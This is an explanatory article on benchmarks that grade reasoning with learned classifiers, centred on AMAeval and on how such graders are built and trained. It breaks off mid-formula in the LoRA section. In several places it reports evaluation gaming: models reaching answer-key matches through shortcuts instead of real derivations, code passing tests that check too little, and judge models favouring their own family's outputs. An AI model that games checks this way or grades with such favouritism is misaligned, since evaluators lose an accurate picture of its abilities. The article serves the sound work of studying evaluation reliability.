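# Benchmarks that grade reasoning with a trained classifier: how they work and how they fail

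## From answer keys to learned graders

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each test question or scenario is called an item, and whatever the model writes for it is the response. A grader turns each response into a verdict or a number, and the score combines these results, usually by averaging them over all the items. The simplest grader is an answer key, a fixed list of correct answers, with a few lines of code that match each response against the list.

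Some benchmarks contain items for which nobody can write an answer key. The model being tested has to write out a reasoning chain, the steps by which it reaches or defends a conclusion, and a second model, trained on examples of good and bad reasoning, judges the chain's quality. Researchers can test more abilities this way than with an answer key. But errors by either model can affect the score, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether a response was weak or the second model misjudged it.

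### What an answer key misses

Grading with an answer key means checking whether the output equals a predefined correct answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this exact match in its developer documentation. For the item "Write 16/64 in its lowest terms", the key is 1/4. A model that divides the top and bottom by 16 gets the point, but so does one that strikes out the 6 in both numbers. Striking out shared digits is not a valid method (on 12/24 it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2), but the grader compares only the final answer, which is the same in both responses.

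In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on hard science problems. They count a solution as a shortcut if it reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, relies on guessing, searching or a remembered formula instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. An unusual method does not count as a shortcut, and neither does trying out candidates if experts accept that approach and the model covers every case.

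One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got roughly 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until a product matched. Many people would call this a sensible method, and an exact match confirms the answer. It counts as a shortcut only because the researchers take the item to be a test of number theory, so the definition of a shortcut depends heavily on someone's view of what each item is meant to test.

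The main dataset contains 3,528 solutions by eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The problems cover mathematics, physics and chemistry and come from competition-level sets (IMO-Bench, PHYBench, SciOlympiad) and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Among answers that the key marked correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share reached by shortcut, at 8.2%. The highest was 44.1%, for an older model, GPT-4.1, that the team included as a weak baseline. The other nine models fell between 11.0% and 28.8%. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the share that used shortcuts was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

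The team then told three of the models not to take shortcuts and let them decline problems. Under the strictest wording, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and their accuracy against the answer key fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

A panel of three language models, rather than a person, audited the 3,528 solutions by vote, and no model voted on its own work. To build and check the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, one expert to each. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, but an auditor that cleared every solution would have agreed about 65% of the time, because the experts found shortcuts in only about 35% of them. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed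 and wrongly flagged 17% of the honest solutions. An early version of the auditor passed a solution that claimed an exhaustive check that a number was prime. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

Because misses outnumbered false alarms, the team treats its percentages as lower bounds. That holds if shortcuts are about as common as they were among the 300 labelled solutions. For a model that seldom takes shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber misses, which would make its percentage too high. The steep rise from textbook problems to expert ones is more reliable than the figure for any single model, which could be off by a wide margin.

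### Keys and tests contain errors too

The experts who labelled those solutions also found that about 3% of the sampled items were defective, with a wrong reference answer or a problem that has no solution. The share is far higher in some other benchmarks. Software benchmarks replace the answer key with tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. SWE-bench Pro is one such benchmark, with tasks taken from the change histories of real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended it in February as the replacement for an older test that was contaminated, meaning that some of its material had ended up in training data.

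In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported the company's own audit of the replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined those, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all the public tasks). Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

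Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject working code. Some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce, or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that unfinished work passes. Frontier models had reached an 80.3% pass rate on the public tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must have passed some of the broken ones too.

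### An item that no key can grade

People can repair a faulty answer key with enough effort because there is a right answer to find. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMAeval, a benchmark that grades moral reasoning with a trained classifier. In one of its dilemmas, which has no such answer, a doctor named Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants to end their life through assisted suicide, and he must decide what to do.

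One response might start from the sanctity of life, derive a duty to preserve the patient's life, and conclude that Lucas must refuse. Another might start from compassion and reach the opposite conclusion with equal care. Suppose the answer key is "refuse". A grader using that key would fail the careful argument for helping the patient and pass a response whose reason for refusing is that Lucas has a busy week. Galatolo and colleagues object more generally that when a grader checks only the verdict, nobody can tell whether a correct verdict came from valid inference, an accidental correlation in the training data or pattern matching.

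Some evidence suggests that a grader can judge the quality of moral reasoning separately from its conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a rubric listing points that a good answer should make or avoid. Experts wrote strong answers on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 when graded against the rubrics, a difference well within chance. An answer key with one correct conclusion per dilemma would have failed one answer in each pair. Thirty dilemmas are too few, however, to rule out a small bias in the rubrics toward one side.

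### The kinds of grader

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the graders that developers use when they train models to reason. Its main distinction is between hard-coded checkers, which need a known answer or a set of tests, and learned graders, which can assess a response to a question that has neither. The table divides graders into slightly finer categories.

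| Grader | What it needs | What it returns | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| String or rule match | An answer key or tests; responses in a set format | Pass or fail | Ignores the reasoning; can reject a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Verifier with a reference answer | A reference answer, and a rule or model that decides whether two answers are equivalent | Match or no match | Ignores the reasoning; inherits errors in the reference |
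| Prompted judge | A general language model and written grading instructions, often with a rubric | A verdict or score, often with a written critique | Depends on the wording of the instructions and on the judge's own ability |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples of good and bad responses, and a model to train on them | A verdict or a score, often between 0 and 1 | Unreliable on responses unlike its training examples |
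| Process reward model | Reasoning chains divided into steps, with a label for each step | One score per step | Labels are expensive, and the boundaries of a step are unclear |

A verifier accepts a wider range of answers than a string match does. Ren and colleagues used one for the correctness half of their study, and it accepted numbers within 5% of the reference and formulas algebraically equivalent to it. On the fraction item, such a verifier would accept both 0.25 and 1/4, but it would still give full marks to the solver who struck out the digits.

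A prompted judge reads the whole response and needs no training for the task, but its instructions take work to write. For *MoReBench*, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 rubric criteria, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. A rubric can have much the same faults as an answer key. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyses the benchmark and attributes part of its pessimistic result to the wording and coverage of the experts' criteria, rather than to the quality of the models' moral analysis.

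To build a trained classifier, people label examples, and a training procedure adjusts the grader's internal weights until its scores fit the labels. Training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, a language model that already follows written instructions. Liu and colleagues report that, on some reasoning tasks, graders that write a critique before scoring typically do better than score-only graders built on the same model, though they take longer to run. Score-only graders have particular trouble when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training examples.

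A process reward model scores each step given the problem and the steps before it. The score of step *i* is *r*ᵢ = *R*(*p*, *τ*₁…*τ*ᵢ₋₁, *τ*ᵢ), where *p* is the problem and the *τ*'s are the steps. These scores show where a chain goes wrong, which a single score for the whole chain cannot do. However, checking steps one by one does not reliably catch shortcuts, since a shortcut such as a search through candidate answers may contain no false step. When Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step checker over correct solutions, it passed 14.7% of those with shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of those without shortcuts for local slips.

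### Measuring agreement with people

Anyone who relies on a learned grader needs to know how closely its verdicts match human ones. Accuracy is the share of reasoning chains on which the grader and people agree. If people reject two of ten chains, a grader that accepts all ten is 80% accurate, even though it misses both of the chains people rejected.

F1 exposes this. For a chosen class, here the bad chains, it combines precision (the share of the grader's rejections that are right) with recall (the share of the bad chains that it rejects):

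F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The grader that accepts everything has an F1 of 0. A grader that correctly rejects one bad chain, wrongly rejects one good chain and accepts the other bad chain also has an accuracy of 80%, but its F1 is 0.5. Papers often give macro-F1, the average of the F1 values for each class. *MoReBench* reports each prompted judge's lowest macro-F1 across five groupings of the responses. The best judge, GPT-5, reached 77.46%, and the developers chose a model that reached 76.29% at about one-eightieth of the cost. Two further rates show which way a grader errs: sensitivity, the share of good responses that it accepts, and specificity, the share of bad responses that it rejects.

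All these figures take the human labels as the truth, so it matters whether people agree among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha measures that agreement after allowing for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Say two people each reject two of the ten chains but have only one rejection in common. They differ on two chains, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Pool their twenty labels (sixteen acceptances, four rejections), draw two at random, and the two will differ about 34% of the time, so *D*ₑ is 0.34. Alpha comes to about 0.41, although the two people agreed on eight chains out of ten. Social scientists commonly ask for at least 0.8, and draw only tentative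 conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

Researchers call benchmarks "dynamic" in three unrelated senses, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a score can show.

Benchmark developers may keep producing new items. *ThinkBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite published questions, changing the setting but keeping the answer, to catch models that had memorised the originals. For example, a problem about logarithms of *x* and *y* became one about the growth rates of two plant species, with the same numerical answer. On questions from 1983–2023 in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, models from early 2025 and before lost an average of 24.9% of their accuracy after the rewriting, against 11.8% on questions from 2024, which were less likely to be in their training data. Huang and colleagues attribute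 the difference to leaked questions. Part of each drop comes from their formula, which takes the worst result from three distorted versions of every question, so a model whose answers vary from run to run loses points even if it memorised nothing. The 2024 set also has only 30 original questions.

Updating the grader can change the verdicts even if the items and responses stay the same. Ren and colleagues started with a single model as auditor, compared its verdicts with the experts' labels, rewrote its instructions and replaced it with a panel of three, which raised agreement with the experts from 71.6% to 75.4%. Scores from before and after such a change are comparable only if somebody grades the old responses again.

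"Dynamic" may also mean that the model writes its own reasoning instead of judging text that the researchers supply. Galatolo and colleagues use the word this way. In the static part of AMAeval, a model rates reasoning chains that people have already labelled, and in the dynamic part it writes the chains itself. The scenarios can stay the same, but nobody has labelled the new chains in advance, so the benchmark needs a trained classifier to grade them.

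## AMAeval: a classifier that grades moral reasoning

Some philosophers have proposed artificial moral assistants, systems that would help people think through ethical decisions. Galatolo and colleagues built AMAeval to measure how well language models could do this job and presented it at the European AI conference ECAI in October 2025. They split the job into four steps. Given a scenario and a set of moral values, the assistant lists the actions open to the person, works out the consequences of each action, turns each value into a rule that fits the scenario, and checks the consequences against those rules. AMAeval tests only the last two steps because the researchers assume any current model can manage the first two.

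AMAeval takes its values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that people across cultures share a few basic moral concerns. It uses five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier test based on the same theory, but it doesn't include reasoning. In one part, the model reads a moral statement, answers "agree" or "disagree", and is scored against average human opinion. If people rated the statement 2.73 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, the model earns 2.73 points for agreeing and 2.27 for disagreeing.

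### From a value to a verdict

Task 1 in AMAeval is to derive a rule, called a precept, from a value. In the case of Lucas, the doctor whose terminally ill patient wants to die, one chain of reasoning in the dataset goes from the value of sanctity, through the claim that life is inherently valuable, to the precept that one should uphold the sanctity of life.

Galatolo and colleagues call this step abductive, meaning that it goes from a fact to something that would imply it. Here the fact is an assumption, that Lucas honours sanctity in this situation, and the model must find a precept *p* such that if Lucas acts in accordance with *p*, he honours sanctity. More than one precept could do that, for example "never help a patient die" and perhaps "protect the dignity of the dying". A derivation can therefore be more or less convincing, but nobody can prove it correct.

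Task 2 is deductive. Given the precept, an action and the action's consequence, the task is to decide whether the consequence satisfies the precept (1) or contradicts it (0). If Lucas helps the patient to die, he fails to uphold the sanctity of life, so the verdict is 0.

Neither task asks the model to weigh one value against another. A model could do both tasks perfectly for sanctity, and then for care, without ever facing the conflict between them that makes Lucas's choice hard. Yet the researchers say a moral assistant should navigate between conflicting values. AMAeval tests only two components of that ability, so a high score doesn't show that a model has the rest.

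### Forty scenarios and eight annotators

Mid-2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote all the material. The prompts limited each scenario to 100 words and required derivations that "reason organically", without bullet points. This produced 40 scenarios, and pairing each with each of the five values gave 200 chains for Task 1.

For Task 2, the researchers used 20 of the scenarios. For every combination of precept and action, they had the models argue once that the consequence satisfies the precept and once that it contradicts it. This produced 1,090 chains, including many plausible but wrong ones, which a classifier needs to learn from.

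Eight people, all graduate students or above, then labelled the chains, each doing as many as they liked. For Task 1 they rated the derivation from 1 (flawed) to 4 (convincing), or marked it N/A if the value had no bearing on the scenario. In one scenario, Clara discovers that her father has been swindling elderly people. A derivation that started from fairness and ended in a precept to hold exploiters accountable got a 4. Another started from loyalty and ended in the precept that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice. It got a 1, presumably because the precept is based more on justice than on loyalty. Both precepts recommend much the same behaviour, so a key of approved conclusions could not have separated the two derivations as the ratings did.

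In Task 2, annotators labelled each argument right or wrong. In one case, Emma reports her employer's dangerous product. The annotators accepted the argument that she satisfies a precept about public safety, and rejected the counterargument that the authorities might be slow to act. In another case, Julia, a public defender, represents a guilty client, and the annotators rejected the arguments on both sides. The precept requires compassion, but the argument in her favour is about fair legal representation.

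The annotators accepted 561 of the Task 2 chains and rejected 436. They flagged most of the remaining 93 as bad samples, usually because GPT-4o had argued for the wrong side. There were only 545 pairs, so the annotators must have accepted both the argument for and the argument against in at least 16 of them. Under the instructions, they could do this for vague precepts but were supposed to avoid it where possible. They were also told to judge the "intuitive correctness/credibility" of the reasoning. The labels therefore record whether an educated reader found an argument convincing, which is a looser standard than logical validity.

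Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 for Task 1 and 0.70 for Task 2. Both values are barely above 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When the classifier's answer differs from a label, the classifier may be wrong, or another annotator might have chosen the same answer.

### Choosing the classifier

In the static part of the benchmark, a model sees five worked examples and is then scored on how well its ratings match the annotators' labels. For the dynamic part, Galatolo and colleagues used the same labels to train a classifier, following precedents such as DeNEVIL, a 2023 benchmark of language models' ethical values. A mistaken label can therefore make both parts less accurate.

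The researchers trained seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba. They used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also scrambled existing examples to create more wrong ones, because small models often fail by discussing the wrong value or reaching the wrong conclusion. No scenario appeared in both the training and held-out data, so the classifier was tested on dilemmas it had not seen in training.

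| Size (billions of parameters) | Task 1, five classes | Task 1, good or bad | Task 2, good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 1.5 | 28.75% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 26.25% | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 31.25% | 66.25% | 67.5% |
| 14 | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| 32 | 33.75% | 65% | 77.5% |
| 72 | 26.25% | 70% | 75% |

No model size scored above 35% on the original version of Task 1, which treated the four ratings and N/A as separate classes. Always answering 4 would be right on 35.5% of the full dataset, since 71 of its 200 chains have that rating. The researchers switched to a binary version in which 3 and 4 count as good, and chose the 3B model, which was 75% accurate on both tasks. They concluded that increasing the size beyond 3B doesn't help much.

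The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The Task 1 accuracies are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of 80 chains, and the Task 2 accuracies are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40. If so, the 32B model beat the 3B model on Task 2 by one chain, and the 3B model beat the 72B model on binary Task 1 by four. With 80 chains, an observed accuracy of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 65% to 83%, and with 40 chains the range is about 60% to 86%. Chains from the same scenario resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is greater.

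Those test-set sizes are also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix. A fifth of the data went to the held-out set. For Task 1, that means eight scenarios, or 40 chains, and the other 40 may be scrambled examples. For Task 2, it means four scenarios, which would yield about 218 chains at the average number per scenario. If half of the Task 1 test set is scrambled text, the 75% partly reflects the classifier's ability to spot mismatched values, which is probably easier than telling a sound derivation from a subtly bad one.

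The researchers also chose the model size using the same test results that they report. Choosing the best of seven noisy results tends to pick a lucky one, so the 3B model would probably do somewhat worse on new chains. A third set of scenarios, held out until after the choice, would have given a fairer estimate, but with only 40 scenarios the researchers had few to spare.

### How the AMA score is built

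For the dynamic part, Galatolo and colleagues report what they call accuracy, meaning the share of a model's own chains that the classifier accepts. No human checks enter the figure. How far a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time can distort it depends on which way the errors run. The overall result, the AMA score, is

AMA = 0.5 × *F* + 0.5 × *D* − 10 × *M* / 1.5

where *F* is the average of the two static F1 values, *D* is the average of the two dynamic accuracies, and *M* is the mean absolute error on static Task 1, that is, how far the model's ratings are from the annotators' on average. The researchers set the constants 10 and 1.5 themselves, the second of them after seeing how large the models' errors were.

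Two models finished almost level at the top. Their scores, recomputed from the published components, come out as follows.

| | Qwen 2.5-32B | Gemma 3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Static F1, Task 1 and Task 2 | 34.37 and 70.06 | 30.56 and 66.49 |
| Points from the static part | 26.11 | 24.26 |
| Dynamic accuracy, Task 1 and Task 2 | 70.13 and 96.70 | 80.35 and 98.07 |
| Points from the dynamic part | 41.71 | 44.61 |
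| Mean absolute error | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Penalty | 5.60 | 6.93 |
| AMA score, recomputed | 62.22 | 61.93 |
| AMA score, published | 62.19 | 61.94 |

The small differences in the last two rows come from rounding. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, leads by about a point before the penalty and trails by 0.25 after it. That final gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either score over five runs (0.33 and 0.47). The standard deviations measure only variation between runs, so they would not reflect an error that the classifier makes every time. The two models are therefore best treated as tied.

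A 3B classifier grades the dynamic part, which makes up half of the AMA score before the penalty. This part also accounts for most of the difference between good and poor scores. Across all 18 models, its points vary by about 28, compared with about 11 for the static part and 3 for the penalty.

The static part has a problem too, because constant answers score well on Task 1. Answering 4 every time would score 35.5%, and only five of the 18 models did better. Answering 3 every time would give a mean absolute error of 0.79 on the 165 chains with a numerical rating, lower than the best model's 0.84, assuming the published errors also leave out N/A. F1 is harder to raise with a constant answer, which is a good reason to use it for the main static figure.

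### Reading the leaderboard

Galatolo and colleagues conclude that abductive reasoning is harder for language models than deductive reasoning. The comparison is uneven on the static part, because Task 1 has five possible answers and Task 2 has two. On the dynamic part both tasks are binary, and 17 of the 18 models still did worse on Task 1. The exception, Llama 3.2-1B, did badly on both. The dynamic results are better evidence, but the classifier may just be stricter about derivations than about evaluations, and nobody labelled the models' new chains to check.

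The paper's second conclusion, that judging reasoning and producing it are separate abilities, relies on five outliers whose ranks do not match the results table. The paper says that Phi 4-3.8B, a small Microsoft model, falls from 6th on the static part to 14th on the dynamic part. From the averages in the table, it rises from about 15th to 5th. The paper also has Qwen 2.5-7B rising from 12th to 7th, whereas the table has it falling from 7th to 12th. All five outliers move in the opposite direction in the table, so the two columns of ranks were probably swapped. A swap would not change the reported rank correlation between the parts, 0.756, and the two abilities may well be separate. But if the columns were swapped, the examples show that the Phi models rank higher for writing moral reasoning than for judging it.

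Two smaller slips are reason to treat the paper's commentary with some care. The paper says the second-largest model in every family beat the largest, but the larger Llama 3.3-70B scored 46.51 and Llama 3.1-8B scored 45.99. The classifier's chosen learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, is also not among the six the paper lists as tried.

### Text that the classifier never saw

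The classifier learned from chains by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with scrambled versions of those chains. The held-out scenarios came from the same two models, so the 75% figure measures how well the classifier judges their chains about new dilemmas. The benchmark then applies the classifier to chains by 18 Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen models. Its accuracy on those chains is unknown, and Liu and colleagues found that score-only graders have difficulty with this kind of shift.

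After allowing for size, Galatolo and colleagues found that models from Meta's Llama family scored 14 points below Gemma, and they suggest that Llama's training suits it badly to such tasks. They may be right, since Llama 3.3-70B had the lowest static F1 of any model on Task 1, where the classifier plays no part. But it had the third-highest on Task 2, so the weakness isn't general. The classifier may also be marking Llama down for an unfamiliar style. Having people grade a few hundred Llama chains would show whether it is.

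The leaderboard excludes reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. The researchers left them out because they think this train of thought is often more like a stream of consciousness than proper reasoning. This is an odd reason to exclude them, since a reasoning model also writes a final answer, and the classifier could grade the derivation given there and ignore the rest. The leaderboard covers only open, non-reasoning models, so it leaves out most of the systems that people now consult.

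In *MoReBench*, experts write rubrics instead of labelling chains of reasoning. One expert writes the criteria for a case and gives each a weight, and a second expert reviews them. The same criteria apply to any model's answer, but every new case needs a new rubric. If its judgements stay accurate on new dilemmas, AMAeval's classifier can grade them with no further human work, which is its main practical advantage.

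### Qwen grading Qwen

The top-ranked model, Qwen 2.5-32B, and the classifier both come from the Qwen 2.5 family. The classifier might score text from related models too highly, and Galatolo and colleagues report no test for this. If its acceptance rate for Qwen 2.5-32B were just half a percentage point too high on the dynamic part, that would account for the model's entire lead over Gemma 3-12B.

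Evidence from other graders makes the worry reasonable. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), prompted judges from four model families chose the better of two responses in 9,312 comparisons. A judge may prefer its own family's responses simply because they are better, so the researchers compared the support each family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three. Every family received more support from its own judge, including 7.6 percentage points more for Qwen 2.5 and 8.4 more for Gemma 2. Judges found their own family's wording easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

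The effect is not universal, though. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that a 72B Qwen judge scored its own family 2.78% lower than the other judges did, while Gemma and Llama judges scored theirs slightly higher. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a positive bias toward their own outputs in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a negative bias in Llama 3 8B. These were also all prompted judges. Training AMAeval on human labels might or might not have removed any preference for familiar wording.

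The leaderboard provides weak evidence against strong favouritism toward Qwen models. Gemma 3-12B beat every Qwen model on both dynamic tasks. All seven Qwen models also rank lower on the dynamic part, which a Qwen classifier grades, than on the static part, which is graded using human labels. Strong favouritism would more likely have raised their rank on the dynamic part. But the two parts test different abilities, so Qwen models could be worse at writing moral arguments than at rating them and still get a few points too many from the classifier. Separating these effects would require graders from other model families, which Awuni and colleagues used. AMAeval's data and code are public, so a researcher could train a Gemma or Llama classifier on the same labels, regrade the same chains, and see whether the Qwen models' scores fall relative to other models'.

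## How a grader is trained from an instruction-tuned model

To train AMAeval's classifier, Galatolo and colleagues collected responses and labeled each one, decided what the grader would read and return, adjusted the model's weights until its output fit the labels, and picked the score above which a response counts as good. Developers of other graders follow much the same steps but make different choices at each one, and those choices affect which mistakes the grader makes.

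### An early example

Researchers were training graders before instruction-tuned models were common. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to predict human judgements of whether models' answers were true. It also released the training data for this grader, called GPT-judge, so other teams could rebuild it. *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (2023) rebuilt it from Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, and *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service with the default settings.

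GPT-judge agreed with people on 90–96% of the validation answers. It was also 90% accurate on answers from UnifiedQA, a model with a different design and writing style, even though GPT-judge's training data came only from GPT models. It was 89.5% accurate on answers written by people, but 94% of those answers were truthful, so a grader that labeled every one true would have been more accurate.

*WebGPT* (2021) presented an OpenAI model that looks up its answers with a web browser. Its developers graded the plain GPT-3 models with GPT-judge but went back to human graders for the new model, because WebGPT's answers were too unlike GPT-judge's training data.

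### Collecting responses

Training a grader requires examples of bad reasoning, including some that are plausible. If every bad example is off topic, the grader can fit the labels by checking only the topic, without learning anything about reasoning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, deliberately looked for plausible mistakes when training a grader for solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, the current grader scored them, and annotators labelled the highest-scoring solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The grader had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. The team then retrained the grader on the new labels and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all.

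To measure the benefit, Lightman and colleagues ran a similar selection with smaller models, using their best grader in place of the annotators. They estimate that selecting convincing wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did. But selecting this way also meant that only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. The researchers thought this too unbalanced for training a grader that scores whole solutions, so they used random samples for that grader instead.

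A response's source can also reveal its label. If most good examples come from a strong model and most bad ones from a weak model, the grader could learn to recognise the strong model's style. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders to choose the better of two responses, one correct and one incorrect, that always came from the same model, so telling models apart could not help them choose.

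### Labelling the responses

People are the most direct source of labels, but their work needs checking. Lightman and colleagues gave annotators 30 trial questions and kept only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers continued to mix in check questions and removed annotators whose work got worse. Annotators could see each problem's final answer but no model solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving it.

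For problems with a known answer, a program can label each response by matching its final answer. This takes almost no effort, but like an answer key, it accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A solver who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s gets a "good" label, and the grader learns from it. Lightman and colleagues trained small graders on the same solutions with different labels. Labels from their best step-by-step grader gave noticeably better results than labels from answer matching, and they attributed the difference to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

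The remaining option is to have a teacher, usually a larger language model, label the responses. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B as the teacher for a grader of systems that search for documents before they answer. The researchers labelled 50 of the responses themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. They also compared QwQ-32B with a frontier model using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning steps.

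*PRO-Step* attributes the last figure to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds anything useful, and notes that reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit. That may be a fair defence for its purpose, but a benchmark that grades reasoning would depend mostly on the labels where agreement was close to chance.

### What the grader reads

The developer next chooses a template for the grader's input. It usually contains the question, the response and some instructions, and may include a reference answer or a list of criteria. The template should be the same in training and in use, because changing its wording adds another difference between new inputs and the training examples.

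Criteria can come from the mistakes that models make. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave a language model wrong solutions along with the correct answers and had it describe the errors. This produced about 250 error descriptions for each subject, each filed under a keyword. To grade a new solution, the grader picks the keywords that apply and then reads only the errors filed under them. It marks the solution incorrect if any of those errors match.

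Weir and colleagues found that giving a grader criteria raised its accuracy by up to 11.6% on technical subjects such as coding and mathematics, mainly because it caught more errors. Their grader was a prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain required no training. A trained classifier might gain less because it can learn similar criteria from its labels, although nobody can read the criteria it learns.

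### What the grader returns

A language model normally outputs a probability for each possible next word. A developer can turn that into a grade in several ways.

A **score head** is a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, *z*. The sigmoid function then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

*r* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Another method needs no extra layer. The template ends where a verdict word should come, and the developer takes the model's probability that the next word is "good" rather than "bad". Lightman and colleagues trained their step-by-step grader this way because it works with ordinary language-model software.

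The grader can also write a **critique** before giving its verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small Qwen 3 models that chose between two responses. When the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing first, its accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and it used 1.82 times the computation. On comparisons involving mathematics or code, its accuracy rose from 77.06% to 96.08%.

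Written reasoning did not always improve grading. On safety questions, the 4B model did better with a rubric and no written reasoning (95.34%) than with written reasoning and no rubric (87.70%). The 0.6B model scored below 50% on the hardest chat comparisons in both modes, which is worse than guessing. None of these models was trained as a grader, so a small trained classifier could still do well without a critique.

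A direct score is also more useful for benchmarks because it shows how close a response came to passing. A critique usually ends in a pass or fail verdict. To get a graded score, the developer can run the grader several times and take the share of passing verdicts, but this takes several times as much compute.

### Fitting the grader to the labels

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the grader's output is far from the label. For good-or-bad labels the usual choice is cross-entropy:

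*L* = −[*y* ln *r* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *r*)]

Here *y* is the label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and *r* is the grader's score. In one response to the assisted-suicide dilemma, Lucas refuses because he has a busy week. The annotators would presumably reject this response, so *y* = 0. If the untrained grader gives it 0.8, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61. If training lowers the score to 0.3, the loss falls to −ln(0.7) = 0.36.

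Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *r* − *y*, which starts at 0.8 for the busy-week response and would be −0.2 for a good response with the same score. Confident mistakes therefore move the weights most. This also means wrong labels can do a lot of damage. If the grader is confidently right and the label is wrong, training pushes the weights strongly in the wrong direction.

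Other kinds of label need another loss. Liu and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry loss for data in which people have only said which of two responses is better:

*L* = −ln *σ*(*R*⁺ − *R*⁻)

*R*⁺ and *R*⁻ are the raw scores of the better and worse responses, and *σ* is the sigmoid function. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it is −ln *σ*(1) = 0.31 for scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and also for scores of 11.5 and 10.5. A grader trained this way can rank responses, but its scores have no natural pass mark, so a benchmark that reports the share of acceptable responses would need further labels to set one.

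For numerical ratings, developers can train the grader to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. This loss would have suited AMAeval's ratings from 1 to 4, at least for responses that annotators did not mark N/A. Treating the ratings as separate classes ignores that 3 is closer to 4 than 1 is.

### LoRA

A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices, and changing all of them takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method used for AMAeval's classifier, leaves each original matrix *W* alone and learns a correction to it:

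*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

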